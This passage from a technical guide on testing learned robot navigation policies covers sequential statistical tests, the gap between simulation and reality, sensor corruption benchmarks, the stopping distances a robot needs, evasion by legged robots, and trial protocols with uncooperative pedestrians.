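Sequential tests account in advance for these looks at the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for runs that either succeed or fail. The tester sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of runs, then applies the test after each pair of runs to decide whether to stop or continue. It needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential tests.

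A second method, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts graded scores and is simple enough to follow by hand. A number X starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one with the new policy and one with the old, the tester multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, fixed before the pair begins. If the new policy is no better, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. Reaching 20 therefore justifies stopping with an error rate of 5%.

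With ξ held at 0.5, each pair that only the new policy completes multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs raise it above 25. The curved passage in *EIDA* had nine such pairs, so ten pairs were about the right number. Nine successes against seven would leave X at 2.25 or less, and the tester could run more pairs. The published method adjusts ξ as results come in. On existing data from robot arms, that method needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs. Part of the saving comes from graded scores, which separate policies faster than pass or fail. For the carrier, a score for distance covered should not offset a contact.

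Ranking six policies means comparing 15 pairs. Dividing a 5% error rate evenly among them allows only 0.33% for each, which takes many more runs to meet. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes each settled comparison's share of the allowed error rate to those still open and directs new runs to wherever they help most. This took up to 50% fewer real runs than other rigorous methods. Simulated results can set the initial priorities, and if they are wrong, they waste runs but don't make the final ranking less reliable.

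### Whether simulation predicts the real robot

Most testers can't do three hundred hours of driving, but a simulator can supply thousands of runs overnight. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each setting in their main simulator. With that many, chance moves a success rate of 88% by less than one percentage point either way; with 100 runs, it can move it by six. This precision applies only to the simulator results, as their tests on real robots were qualitative.

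Kadian and colleagues measured how well a navigation simulator predicts real-world performance. They scanned a laboratory with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, rebuilt it in the simulator and sent nine policies along the same routes in both, with 405 runs in each. They then calculated the correlation between simulated and real success rates, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.18 with the settings of a 2019 competition. Nearly all the policies scored close to 100% in simulation, but their real scores varied widely.

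One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit. The policies had learned to use this to cut corners, whereas a real robot's bumper stops it on contact. With sliding turned off, the correlation rose to 0.84. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose among 22 combinations of settings by how well simulated results matched real ones for these same nine policies.

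Correlations reported since then for robot arms vary widely. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.58. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, and *RoboWorld* (2026), which generates scenes with a neural network instead of a physics engine, reports 0.99 across eight policies. Simulator faults may explain part of the spread. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), repairing errors in simulated contact raised the rank correlation for five models from 0.40 to 0.97. However, the best four models succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of 30 real runs. These results are too close to separate the four, so the real-world ranking used for comparison was partly due to chance.

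*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that ordinary correlation between simulated and real results becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. It recommends measures based on rank, including one that penalises a simulator more for reversing the order of two policies when their real success rates are far apart. Ranks are enough for choosing between policies but not for deciding whether a robot is safe, because a simulator can rank every policy correctly and still understate all their failure rates.

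There is less evidence for navigation. In *VLAN* (2026), a benchmark for navigation that serves people with different needs, the ranking of models largely held on 30 real trajectories, though its developers call this check preliminary. Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, tested a warehouse robot in a real facility and in a digital copy of it. Training in the copy, partly on simulated images made photorealistic, led to a success rate of 91.7% in the real facility, compared with 65.3% for training on simulation alone. The higher rate was still 8.3 percentage points below that of the company's conventional software. They paired real and simulated tests only for static scenarios, and the obstacles in Kadian's laboratory did not move either. How well simulators predict encounters with people is a separate question, made harder by faults in simulated pedestrians,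 which are discussed later.

A tester does not have to trust the simulator completely to benefit from it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a random sample of scenes both ways and use the difference to correct the rest:

estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

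Suppose the carrier succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 40 other scenes, which the tester also stages in the building, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 75% in reality. The simulated rate is 13 points too high in those 40 scenes, so the estimated real success rate is 90 − 13, or 77%. With robot arms, this method needed 20–25% fewer real runs for an equally precise estimate, but there was no reduction when simulated outcomes predicted real ones too poorly.

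Badithela and colleagues also describe predictive red-teaming, which estimates whether a policy will fail in new conditions without running it in simulation or on a robot. Its ranking of conditions by difficulty has agreed well with real results, so it is useful for choosing which conditions to test first, but it cannot replace the failure count.

### Corrupted inputs in simulation and on a robot

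Standard sets of disturbances let different laboratories run the same test. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested simulated policies with seven visual faults and four movement faults, most of the visual ones at five levels of severity. At the worst level, dirt on the lens cut a camera-only policy's success in reaching given coordinates from 98.8% to 33.6%, while poor light cut it only to 94.4%. The same two faults cut an object detector's accuracy score from 63 to 8 and 7, so testing the detector alone would have made poor light seem as harmful to navigation as dirt.

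Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, added the depth sensor and the instructions. Their benchmark corrupts the colour image in eight ways (such as blur, darkness and lost frames), the depth readings in four (random noise, missing patches, false echoes and coarse rounding) and the written instructions in five, from a change of style to malicious text. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and the main results for the two sensors use 0.5 or 0.6. For each system, a retention score averages the share of clean performance that survives:

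retention = (1/K) Σ (mₖ / m₀)

where m₀ is the clean success rate and mₖ the rate under corruption k, out of K corruptions.

VLFM retained 94% of its success rate under the image faults, the most of the seven systems tested, but random noise in its depth readings lowered its success rate from 50% to zero. The same noise lowered WMNav's success rate only from 55% to 49%, perhaps because WMNav reasons mainly from the colour images. Testers should therefore report the result for each fault as well as the average. They should also report the success rate without faults alongside the share retained, since a robot that drops from 90% to 45% and one that drops from 10% to 5% both retain half.

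Jiang and colleagues then drove a real robot through a laboratory with two of the systems. Without corruption, each reached the goal in 25 steps. With lost frames or a dark, noisy image, the camera-only system failed, and the one with a depth sensor arrived in 50 to 52 steps. When words were missing from the instructions, the camera-only system arrived in 41 steps and the other failed. These results match the trends in simulation. But they report one result per condition and don't say how many times they repeated each run, and after a single success the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. They also fixed the corruptions in advance and left adaptive adversaries for future work.

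### Protecting the people in the trial

Volunteers need protection even when the robot has a good test record. Twenty runs against a foam dummy without contact are still consistent with a contact rate of 14%, so the tester has to assume that the robot may hit the first volunteer. For the carrier, sensible precautions would be a reduced top speed, soft padding, no heavy load and a second person who only watches the robot and holds a wireless emergency stop. The tester should use the dummy throughout for any script that leaves the robot too little room to stop.

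The safety rules for Kadian's experiments required a person to monitor the robot, and a run could continue through 40 collisions with walls and boxes. When people take part, the first contact with a person should end the run, and the plan should state in advance how many such contacts end the whole trial. Before they agree, volunteers need to know that the robot may fail to stop, that cameras will record them and that they can leave at any time. Blinding requires hiding which policy is running, but it never requires hiding the risk. Universities and many companies also require an ethics committee to approve such a plan before anyone takes part.

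## Testing with obstacles that appear suddenly

When someone comes round a corner towards the carrier, the gap between them keeps shrinking while the carrier brakes, because both are still moving. A tester can calculate the smallest gap that leaves the carrier room to stop, then run trials with larger and smaller gaps.

### The stopping gap

Let v be the robot's speed, t its latency, a its braking and u the person's speed. The robot covers v·t before it reacts and v²/(2a) while it brakes. Braking takes v/a seconds, so the person walks for t + v/a seconds in all. To stop before they meet, the robot needs a gap of

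v·t + v²/(2a) + u·(t + v/a)

For the carrier and a person walking at 1.5 m/s, this is 0.30 + 0.33 + 1.45, or about 2.1 m. The person's walking accounts for 70% of the distance.

| Situation | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Carrier at 1.0 m/s, latency 0.3 s, person at 1.5 m/s | 2.1 m |
| Same, but latency 1.0 s | 3.8 m |
| Same as the first, but the person runs at 3 m/s | 3.5 m |
| Same as the first, but the carrier brakes twice as hard | 1.4 m |
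| Same as the first, but the carrier drives at 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m |

Latency is expensive because the two approach each other at 2.5 m/s until the brakes act, so every extra 0.1 s adds 25 cm.

The formula applies to someone walking straight at the robot. Someone who crosses its path from a doorway does not shorten the gap by walking, so the carrier needs only its own 63 cm to stop. People may still walk into a robot that has stopped in time, as pedestrians did in Malmir and colleagues' simulations.

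Researchers usually describe such trials by time instead of distance. The available reaction time runs from when the robot could first sense a threat to when they would collide if the robot did nothing. Without a reaction, the carrier would keep driving at full speed, so a gap of 2.1 m gives it 0.83 s.

### What latency consists of and how to measure it

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) divides latency into sensing, processing the readings, running the policy, communication and motor response. Many simulators pause the physics while the policy computes, so each action seems to take effect at once.

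*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the parts of the reaction delay separately on a two-armed robot. The robot's joints swung gently back and forth while a camera filmed a marker on the robot and a screen showing the computer's clock. The difference between the clock time in an image and the time the image arrived gave the camera's delay, about 50 ms. Comparing the commanded swing with the filmed one showed that the arm itself lagged by 15 ms. The vision-language-action model needed 62 ms to compute, so the total delay was at least 127 ms, not counting preprocessing, network transfer and queues. A version of the model that ran 2.8 times as fast, in 22 ms, shortened this total by only 31%.

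On other machines, the mechanics cause most of the delay. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a humanoid robot copied a person's movements with a delay of 54 ms, 46 ms of which came from its joints lagging behind their targets. For a remotely driven vehicle, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) attributes nearly 400 of 500 ms to the camera and the steering mechanism. A developer who reports the policy's computing time as the robot's latency may therefore be leaving out most of the delay.

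High-speed video can capture the whole delay. *Phone2Act* (2026) reports 350–440 ms for an industrial arm that follows a hand-held phone, measured from video at 240 frames a second. For the carrier, the tester could film a foam board springing into view alongside a lamp that lights when the wheel speed has dropped by 5%. The number of frames between the two events, divided by 240, gives the latency in seconds. The tester then subtracts 0.03 s, the time the 5% drop takes at full braking. The frame interval and the judgement of whoever marks the frames limit the precision, as *Teleopit* (2026) notes of its own measurements.

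The tester should measure latency several times, including in poor light and with the person in dark clothing, because it varies with the computer's workload and with how easily the sensors detect the person. The tester should plan for the slow cases: if the carrier usually reacts within 0.3 s but sometimes takes 0.6 s, it needs 2.8 m to stop instead of 2.1 m. The formula also assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately. If the force builds up steadily over 0.2 s, the effect is the same as 0.1 s of extra latency.

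### REBot: evasion from a standing start

Legged robots can jump aside as well as stop, which makes them popular for tests with very short reaction times. In *REBot*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to evade fast-approaching objects. (Zihao Xu's group, at the National University of Singapore, is separate from the one that developed *NavRL++*.) The robot stands still until an obstacle moves towards it, then an evasion policy makes it jump away or crouch. If this leaves the robot tilted too far, too low or with its joints moving too fast, a separate recovery policy returns it to a stable stance.

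Both policies came from reinforcement learning in simulation. The evasion policy practised first with stationary obstacles that suddenly appeared nearby, then with moving ones. Xu and colleagues compared the robot with two earlier methods in simulation:

| Reaction time available | REBot | Agile But Safe | Reactive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.5 s | 5% avoided | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5–1.5 s | 65% | 11% | 9% |
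| 1.5–4.0 s | 81% | 51% | 41% |

The comparison makes REBot look better than it should, because Agile But Safe is a controller for fast-running robots that avoid stationary obstacles and Reactive RL was designed for drones. REBot's own failures are more informative. Even with 1.5 s or more to react, it failed to avoid 19% of the obstacles. It also needed more time to avoid obstacles from behind than from the front, because its legs are better at jumping backwards than forwards. Tests that only used obstacles from the front would therefore overestimate its performance.

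A robot that can fall over must also recover after avoiding an obstacle. Without the recovery policy, the avoidance rate in the middle range of reaction times fell only from 65% to 63%, but the recovery rate fell from 59% to 31%.

The researchers attacked the real robot from the front and sides by poking at it with a stick, throwing balls and aiming kicks. It avoided 56% of these attacks, with a recovery rate of 53%, but the meaning of the second figure is unclear. Xu and colleagues define it as a share of the successful evasions, so the robot would have both evaded and recovered in only about 30% of trials. But their simulated recovery rates look like shares of all trials (one is given as 0% when there were no successful evasions, so a share of evasions would be undefined). In that case, the robot both evaded and recovered in 53% of real trials. They do not say how many real trials they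 ran, so neither figure has a margin of error.

Two conditions made the real trials easier than work in a corridor. The robot started from a standstill, so it did not have to slow down. A motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room that tracks reflective markers, supplied the positions of the robot and the obstacle to within a millimetre. The 56% therefore measures how well the robot chose and carried out its movements when external cameras located it and the obstacle.

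### APREBot: sensing on board

The group's next robot, *APREBot* (Xu, Sima and colleagues, 2025), had to find the obstacles itself. It is the same model of robot, fitted with a lidar that covers all directions and a forward-facing depth camera. Software groups the lidar points into objects, tracks them and gives each a threat score that rises as the object gets closer or approaches faster. The robot turns towards the object with the highest score so that the camera can locate it more accurately. A small network predicts where the object will be one step later, to compensate for delays. The robot backs away when the threat is low, and an evasion policy adapted from REBot takes over as the threat rises.

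In real trials with people, balls and sticks, APREBot avoided 78.7% of the obstacles, while three systems that used only lidar avoided 34.8%, 52.1% and 66.9%. The researchers report 50 trials, but no whole number of successes out of 50 gives 78.7%, so the figure is presumably an average over groups of trials. If it corresponds to about 39 successes in 50, against 33 in 50 for the best of the other systems, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.27. Chance could therefore explain APREBot's lead over that system, but not its lead over the weakest one.

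APREBot had the highest success rate from every direction, and its lead was largest for obstacles from behind and from its blind sides. Xu and colleagues plot these rates but don't list them, so the size of the lead can only be estimated. Part of the lead comes from turning to face the threat. When they disabled the turning, the overall avoidance rate fell to 69.8%. It fell markedly for obstacles from the rear and sides, and less for those in front. Disabling the prediction lowered the overall rate to 74.5%.

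APREBot's 78.7% with its own sensors and REBot's 56% with motion capture are not comparable, because the two sets of trials used different mixes of attacks. APREBot's included slow, steady approaches, which leave plenty of time to react. Motion capture gives better information about the obstacle, so it is very unlikely to have lowered REBot's rate.

### UEREBot: evasion on the way to a goal

Unlike the previous two robots, the one in *UEREBot* (Xu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had to reach a destination across rough ground, slopes or steps, with furniture and boxes in the way. One policy follows a path to the destination, another computes an evasive movement, and a learned component blends their commands according to the level of threat. If the blended command would take the robot into a fixed obstacle or the most threatening moving one, a safety layer replaces it with the nearest safe command.

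In simulation, UEREBot avoided every moving obstacle in 81% of runs, and in 74% it also reached the goal without hitting anything fixed. The best of three other systems achieved 61% and 54%. Replacing the blending with an abrupt switch between the two policies lowered the 74% to 63%, and the switch sometimes made the robot fall over. Removing the safety layer lowered the 74% to 68%, mainly because the robot ran into fixed obstacles when evading moving ones. Tests in an empty hall would not reveal that failure, so the tester should put furniture where the robot is likely to dodge.

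The researchers then ran 200 real trials, indoors and outdoors, with thrown balls, stick pokes and pedestrians approaching fast. The robot reached the goal without hitting a fixed obstacle in 75% of them, avoided the moving obstacles in 70%, and did both in 64% (±7 points). So in 11% of trials it reached the goal without hitting a fixed obstacle but hit a moving one.

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in performance from simulation to longer latency from the limited onboard computer, noisy or missing readings, and more complicated ground. This is plausible, since their simulation varied the latency only from 0 to 0.06 s, and the upper limit is about half the delay that Wu and colleagues measured on their arms, though the two machines are very different. But Xu and colleagues do not say how many failures each factor caused, so a developer would not know what to fix first.

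### Seen too late, decided wrongly or unable to move in time

If the carrier hits someone who appeared suddenly, it may have seen them too late, made the wrong decision, or been physically unable to stop. The right fix depends on the cause, since a better sensor does not make up for weak brakes, and more training does not help if the person was hidden until the last moment. Plotting success against reaction time does not separate the causes, because all three problems get worse with less time. In *Learning Agile Humanoid Dodgeball with Onboard Monocular Vision* (Tian, An and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid dodged 98–100% of balls launched from 5 m at 6 m/s, but only 33–41% of those launched from 2.5 m at 10 m/s. In the harder setting, the robot had less time to move, and its vision software also failed to recognise a larger share of the approaching balls as threats.

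Experiments that change only one part of the system are more useful. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) launched the same simulated balls at humanoids that received different information about the ball. With their basic training method, a policy given the ball's exact position avoided 98% of single throws, one with a fixed head camera avoided 86%, and one with a camera that always pointed at the ball avoided 96%, so most of the loss came from what the robot could see. This result depends on the training, however. When the reward also penalised letting the ball close in on any part of the body, the fixed camera did slightly better than exact positions (90% against 88%). Yang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each case, so differences of a few points may reflect training rather than sight.

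They also launched the balls at a robot that stood still, and only 4% of throws missed it. This control is valuable because it shows how often throws would miss without any evasion.

Wrong decisions show up when the body, the information and the time are all the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Dodgeball*, gave every policy the exact position of the ball and compared their own training method with REBot's, which they had adapted to a humanoid. When a ball was 0.8–1.2 s away at launch, their policy dodged 95% of throws and the REBot version 34%. The humanoid was evidently capable of dodging nearly all of them, so the REBot version's extra failures came from what it had learned to do. (REBot's method was designed for four legs, so this says little about how good it is on its original robot.)

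Physical limits are harder to establish. With less than 0.4 s to react, even the better policy dodged only 12% of the balls, but a future policy might do better. On a real humanoid with motion capture, it dodged 22 of 30 balls, and the failures were six hits and two falls. Most of the hits came from balls aimed at the torso at more than about 8 m/s, which the robot began to dodge but ran out of time. In another failure, the robot stepped aside from a rolling ball but touched it with its swinging foot. Zhang and colleagues could tell this badly chosen step from a lack of time only because they examined the failures one by one.

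### A test that tells the causes apart

On the carrier, a tester can replace the sensing and the decision one at a time. A foam dummy on a rail comes out from behind a screen and moves towards the carrier at 1.5 m/s. A light gate, a beam that the dummy breaks, registers the moment it emerges. The tester runs the same encounter in three ways:

| Run | What detects the dummy | What decides | Likely cause if contact first occurs here |
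|---|---|---|---|
| A | The light gate | A fixed rule: brake fully | The carrier cannot stop in time |
| B | A tracking system that supplies exact positions | The learned policy | The policy decides wrongly or too slowly |
| C | The carrier's own sensors | The learned policy | The carrier sees the dummy too late or inaccurately |

With these speeds and brakes, the stopping gap simplifies to 1.33 m plus 2.5 m for every second of latency. If the signal from the light gate takes 0.05 s to reach the brakes, run A needs just under 1.5 m. If the dummy emerges at 1.8 m, the carrier has to react within 0.19 s. If it stops in runs A and B but makes contact in run C, its brakes and policy are good enough but its sensing is not. At 2.8 m it has nearly 0.6 s to react, so contact in run C would point to a much slower or less reliable sensor. Testing several gaps therefore shows both where the fault is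 and how large it is.

Contact in run A can still result from an error by the policy, because the policy set the speed at which the robot approached the screen. At half that speed, the robot would need only 0.7 m to stop. The tester should do run A at both the policy's chosen speed and a lower one. If only the lower speed prevents contact, the error was the approach speed, which the policy chose before the dummy appeared.

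As a check, the software log should record when the sensing software first reports the dummy, when the policy first commands braking and when the wheels begin to slow, all on the same clock as the light gate. A long delay before the first report means late detection, and a long delay between the report and the command means a slow or wrong decision. If the wheels respond late to the command, the fault is mechanical.

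Two more kinds of run help the tester avoid misreading the results. In one, the carrier drives on unloaded with the policy switched off, to confirm that the dummy would have hit it. In the other, the dummy stays behind the screen, which shows whether the policy simply stops at every doorway. The tester should mix both kinds with the other runs in random order, and count contacts over at least 20 runs of each kind at each gap.

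An end-to-end policy has no input for an exact position, so run B is impossible. The tester can instead make the dummy easy to see by lighting it well and leaving it in full view for several seconds before it moves. If the carrier then stops in time, late detection probably caused the earlier contacts. If it still hits the dummy at a gap where run A succeeded, the policy probably reacts wrongly to an approaching person, though the network may not recognise the dummy at all. The tester can help distinguish these two causes by repeating the run with a dummy in different clothes, or with a volunteer who walks slowly towards the carrier and stops well short of it.

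## Testing with people who do not give way

Two people who meet in a corridor usually both step aside a little. Many learned policies are trained in simulators where every pedestrian does the same, so their training never includes a person who doesn't step aside. Testers have to include such a person, and a few published protocols describe how.

### How simulated pedestrians share the work

The usual model of a simulated pedestrian is ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), originally a method for steering groups of robots. Samavi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *SICNav*, give a clear account of it. Each pedestrian has a preferred velocity, v_pref, which points towards its goal. For each neighbour, ORCA works out which velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, such as 2 s, and draws a line that rules them out. The pedestrian then takes the velocity v that minimises

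‖v − v_pref‖²

among those that remain and are within its top speed.

The lines are calculated as if the neighbour follows the same rule, so each of the two makes only half the correction. Suppose the carrier and a person 50 cm wide approach each other head-on. They need 55 cm sideways between their centres to pass, so each has to move 27.5 cm. If the carrier does its half and the person walks straight on, they still overlap by 27.5 cm. The carrier can correct its path again in later cycles, but it has less distance left to do so.

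A policy trained among simulated pedestrians who do half the work of avoiding collisions can learn to rely on them, and may even learn to drive at people because they always make room. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) cites an experiment in which an agent that made no attempt to avoid anyone was safer in an ORCA crowd than the ORCA agents were. A good safety score in such a simulator can therefore come entirely from the pedestrians' efforts. The paper also cites a criticism that crowd simulators assume pedestrians know everything about their surroundings and all behave alike.

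Learned policies can fail more often when pedestrians move differently than they did in training. Samavi and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning policies among ORCA pedestrians, then tested them with a different model, in which simulated forces pull pedestrians towards their goals and push them away from each other. With five pedestrians, the success rate of one policy, SARL, fell from 97% to 92%, and that of the other, RGL, fell from 50% to 17%. RGL's collision rate fell slightly, but it froze far more often. A hand-written planner improved from 68% to 95% with the new pedestrians, so they were not inherently harder to navigate around.

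### Cooperative, aggressive and distracted walkers

Poddar and colleagues tested a real robot with three kinds of pedestrian. Other laboratories can copy the protocol with little more than floor tape and a way to track positions. The robot, which balances on a ball, crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 m space diagonally at a preferred speed of 0.8 m/s.

| Walker | Instructions | Trials per method |
|---|---|---|
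| Cooperative | Three people walk naturally between the corners | 20 |
| Aggressive | One person swaps corners with the robot, walking straight at normal speed and leaving all the avoiding to it | 10 |
| Distracted | One person crosses from left to right, then quickly turns back | 10 |

The only learned part of the system was the prediction of people's movements. A hand-written planner chose the robot's movement by comparing ten possible directions ten times a second, so the trials do not show how a learned policy would have steered. The researchers compared three predictors. One kept each person's current velocity constant. The other two used S-GAN, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians, with one making a single guess about where everyone would go and the other making 20. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions, with the error at the end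 of the prediction in brackets.

| Predictor | Cooperative | Aggressive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m (0.64 m) | 0.33 m (0.54 m) | 0.46 m (0.75 m) |
| S-GAN, one guess | 0.36 m (0.58 m) | 0.39 m (0.64 m) | 0.50 m (0.83 m) |
| S-GAN, 20 guesses | 0.26 m (0.39 m) | 0.28 m (0.42 m) | 0.35 m (0.53 m) |

The constant-velocity predictor did best with the aggressive walker, who walks straight ahead at a steady speed. Because this person is easy to predict, the script mainly tests whether the robot will do all the avoiding. The distracted walker was the hardest to predict for all three methods, so that script tests how the robot responds when its prediction is wrong.

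Better prediction did not make the robot measurably safer or faster. S-GAN with 20 guesses had the smallest error in every condition, but none of the differences in closest approach or travel time was statistically significant. Ten or 20 trials would reveal only a large benefit, so a small one remains possible. Poddar and colleagues suggest that even the best predictor was too inaccurate for such a tight space, since its error was often close to a metre. The scoring may also have overstated S-GAN's accuracy. In their tests on recorded and simulated pedestrians, they scored only the best of the 20 guesses. If they did the same in the real trials, the robot could not have used part of S-GAN's advantage, because it could not know in advance which guess was best.

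Two changes would make the protocol suit the carrier better. The distracted walker should turn back at a mark on the floor, so that every policy is tested on the same reversal. The aggressive walker needs a rule for when to stop, because a robot that brakes in time will still be in the way. The volunteer could stop a metre short of the carrier and record the trial as "path not cleared", and the log would show whether the carrier was still moving.

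Ordinary people who are busy behave much like this "aggressive" walker, so the name is misleading. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 40 pairs of people build towers of blocks in a 3.5 m square while a robot drove between their tables at up to 0.3 m/s. Nobody told the participants to obstruct it. The researchers scored how much each side did to prevent collisions, positive for moving out of the way and negative for moving further into it.

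In Michigan, the robot weighed 24.5 kg and scored 0.03 on average. The people there scored −0.04, which means they slightly increased the risk of a collision. In Toulouse, a 227 kg robot scored 0.18 and the people scored 0.02. People may give way more readily to a large machine, though the sites also differed in other ways. The Michigan participants often ignored the small robot and reached around it, and it got stuck near its destinations.

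Stratton and colleagues also tried a robot that did not perceive people at all. Judged on productivity alone, it did better than the robots with any of the four predictors. It reached more destinations per second, presumably because people worked around it.

### Training a policy to be wary

One remedy is to teach the policy which people to be careful with. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, modified SARL in three steps. They began by making the simulated pedestrians erratic, using the formula

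a = (1 − ρ)·a_ORCA + ρ·a_random

where a is the pedestrian's movement and ρ is its unpredictability. The maximum ρ rose in stages to 0.5 during training. They then added a network that estimates each pedestrian's ρ from its past movements. Finally, they changed the reward so that the robot lost points for coming within ρ + 0.2 m of a pedestrian. That is 20 cm for a perfectly predictable person and 70 cm for one with a ρ of 0.5.

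The policies then ran in 100 simulated scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians. Some pedestrians followed ORCA, some a learned avoidance policy, and some walked straight on.

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Total collisions | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 26% | 153 | 0% |
| With erratic pedestrians in training | 13% | 39 | 2% |
| With the estimate of ρ as well | 20% | 84 | 5% |
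| With the new reward as well | 11% | 28 | 2% |

Pohland and colleagues report 82% fewer collisions, a drop from 153 to 28. One run can contain several collisions, and the share of runs with any collision fell by 58%. Most of the improvement came from the erratic pedestrians alone, and the full method's further drop from 13 to 11 runs in 100 could easily be chance. The full method also reduced the time the robot spent in people's personal space (10.8% against 13.5%). In a separate test, policies trained to keep a larger fixed distance from everyone often ran out of time.

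The hardware trial was much easier than the simulation. A small wheeled robot with a forward-facing camera met people who crossed its path, passed it, walked ahead of it, stood still or stopped. Standing and stopping were new to the policy because the ORCA pedestrians it trained with never stopped moving. The policy kept the robot further from these people than the original SARL did, but the researchers give no counts. They did not test zigzagging or other haphazard walking because the robot processed images slowly and had a narrow view.

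Pohland and colleagues acknowledge that a robot also needs enough space to keep its distance. When a person stands in the middle of the two-metre corridor, the carrier has only 15 cm to spare, so it cannot stay 20 cm away even from someone predictable and would have to slow down or wait.

### People who walk at the robot

Fan, Long and colleagues (2018) describe an early trial in real crowds in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their policy only in simulation, with other robots running the same policy, then tested it in a canteen, a market and a street, where curious people sometimes blocked the robot suddenly. They report that the robot avoided these people safely but sped up and braked abruptly in dense surroundings. They give no count of encounters or failures.

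Samavi and colleagues tested SICNav, a hand-written optimiser that predicts people's movements with ORCA and plans the robot's movement at the same time. In 80 ordinary runs, one to three people crossed a room of 5 by 9 m while the robot drove through the middle. In a separate episode, two people deliberately walked straight towards the robot without trying to avoid it. SICNav predicted that they would go round the robot. When they kept coming, it replanned ten times a second, and the robot reversed for about eight seconds. Once they stopped, the robot drove around one of them and continued to its goal.

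The episode shows that a planner with a wrong model of people can still avoid contact if it corrects itself often enough. But it is a single episode under favourable conditions. Motion-capture cameras gave the robot everyone's position, and there was free space behind the robot. The carrier might have a closed door behind it or no rear-facing sensor, so the tester should repeat this script with a wall two metres behind the robot, using a padded dummy on a rail in place of the volunteers.

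### Newer simulators and real trials

*FLUX* (March 2026) presents a learned navigation policy and a benchmark, DynBench, which drops ORCA because it makes crowds unnaturally coordinated. Each pedestrian walks between three points and sometimes pauses or looks around. Pedestrians move at 1.1 m/s and the robot at no more than 0.5 m/s, so it cannot outrun them and has to plan ahead. Among 10 to 15 pedestrians, the *FLUX* policy reached its goal in 64.0% of runs, compared with 59.3% for an earlier policy, NavDP. Training with moving pedestrians accounted for only 1.2 points of that gain, a difference that could be due to chance even with 600 runs for each version.

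DynBench pedestrians are less predictable than ORCA pedestrians, but they still steer around obstacles, and none of them tries to block the robot. The developers also drove wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots past real pedestrians, but they report no success rate for these runs.

A simulator can also include people who ignore the robot. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes them with pedestrians who adapt to the robot, and varies the proportions. This is easy to do and gives a useful curve of success against the share of uncooperative people. It doesn't reproduce negotiation, in which each side watches what the other does. *RANGER* (November 2026) still lists as a limitation that its simulated pedestrians do not fully model mutual yielding.

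Trials on real robots can fill this gap. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents and tests MINav, a method for training a robot to find a place shown in a photograph. The robot explored a furnished office by itself for two hours, and a laptop then trained the policy on the recorded images and movements. During the test, a pedestrian walked about continuously, staying in view of the robot's camera and deliberately obstructing its path.

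| Robot | Success without the pedestrian | Success with the pedestrian | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 100% | 100% | 13 s, then 14 s |
| Wheeled | 92% | 88% | 8 s, then 14 s |

These figures come from five destinations that the researchers chose because the robot already reached them reliably with nobody around. In the main experiment, which used eight destinations in the same kind of office, the robot succeeded in 85–88% of runs with nobody in the way. Choosing reliable destinations makes it easier to attribute failures to the pedestrian, but it excludes those where the robot already had trouble and a distraction might do the most harm. The 100% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the robot would succeed in a busy office. If the researchers made five runs to each destination, as in the main experiment, 25 successes would also be consistent with a failure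 rate of up to 11%.

A separate lidar rule stopped the robot from driving forward into anything close, so the trials do not show whether the policy itself would have avoided the pedestrian. The four-legged robot lost only one second on average, so the pedestrian cannot have held it up for long. The wheeled robot took 75% longer, although its success rate dropped only slightly.

Other trials from 2026 tested robots among less cooperative people without asking them to obstruct. *CoopUQ* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran two small robots that shared their sensor data among one to three people who had not been told to avoid them. The robots succeeded in 94% of 48 trials, compared with 58% for an earlier method without sharing. CoopUQ's success rate fell from 100% with one person to 88% with three. When people surrounded a robot, it sometimes hit a wall, or slowed down and moved back and forth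 until time ran out. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026), people in an outdoor gym often blocked a robot's path, and it turned aside to let them pass.

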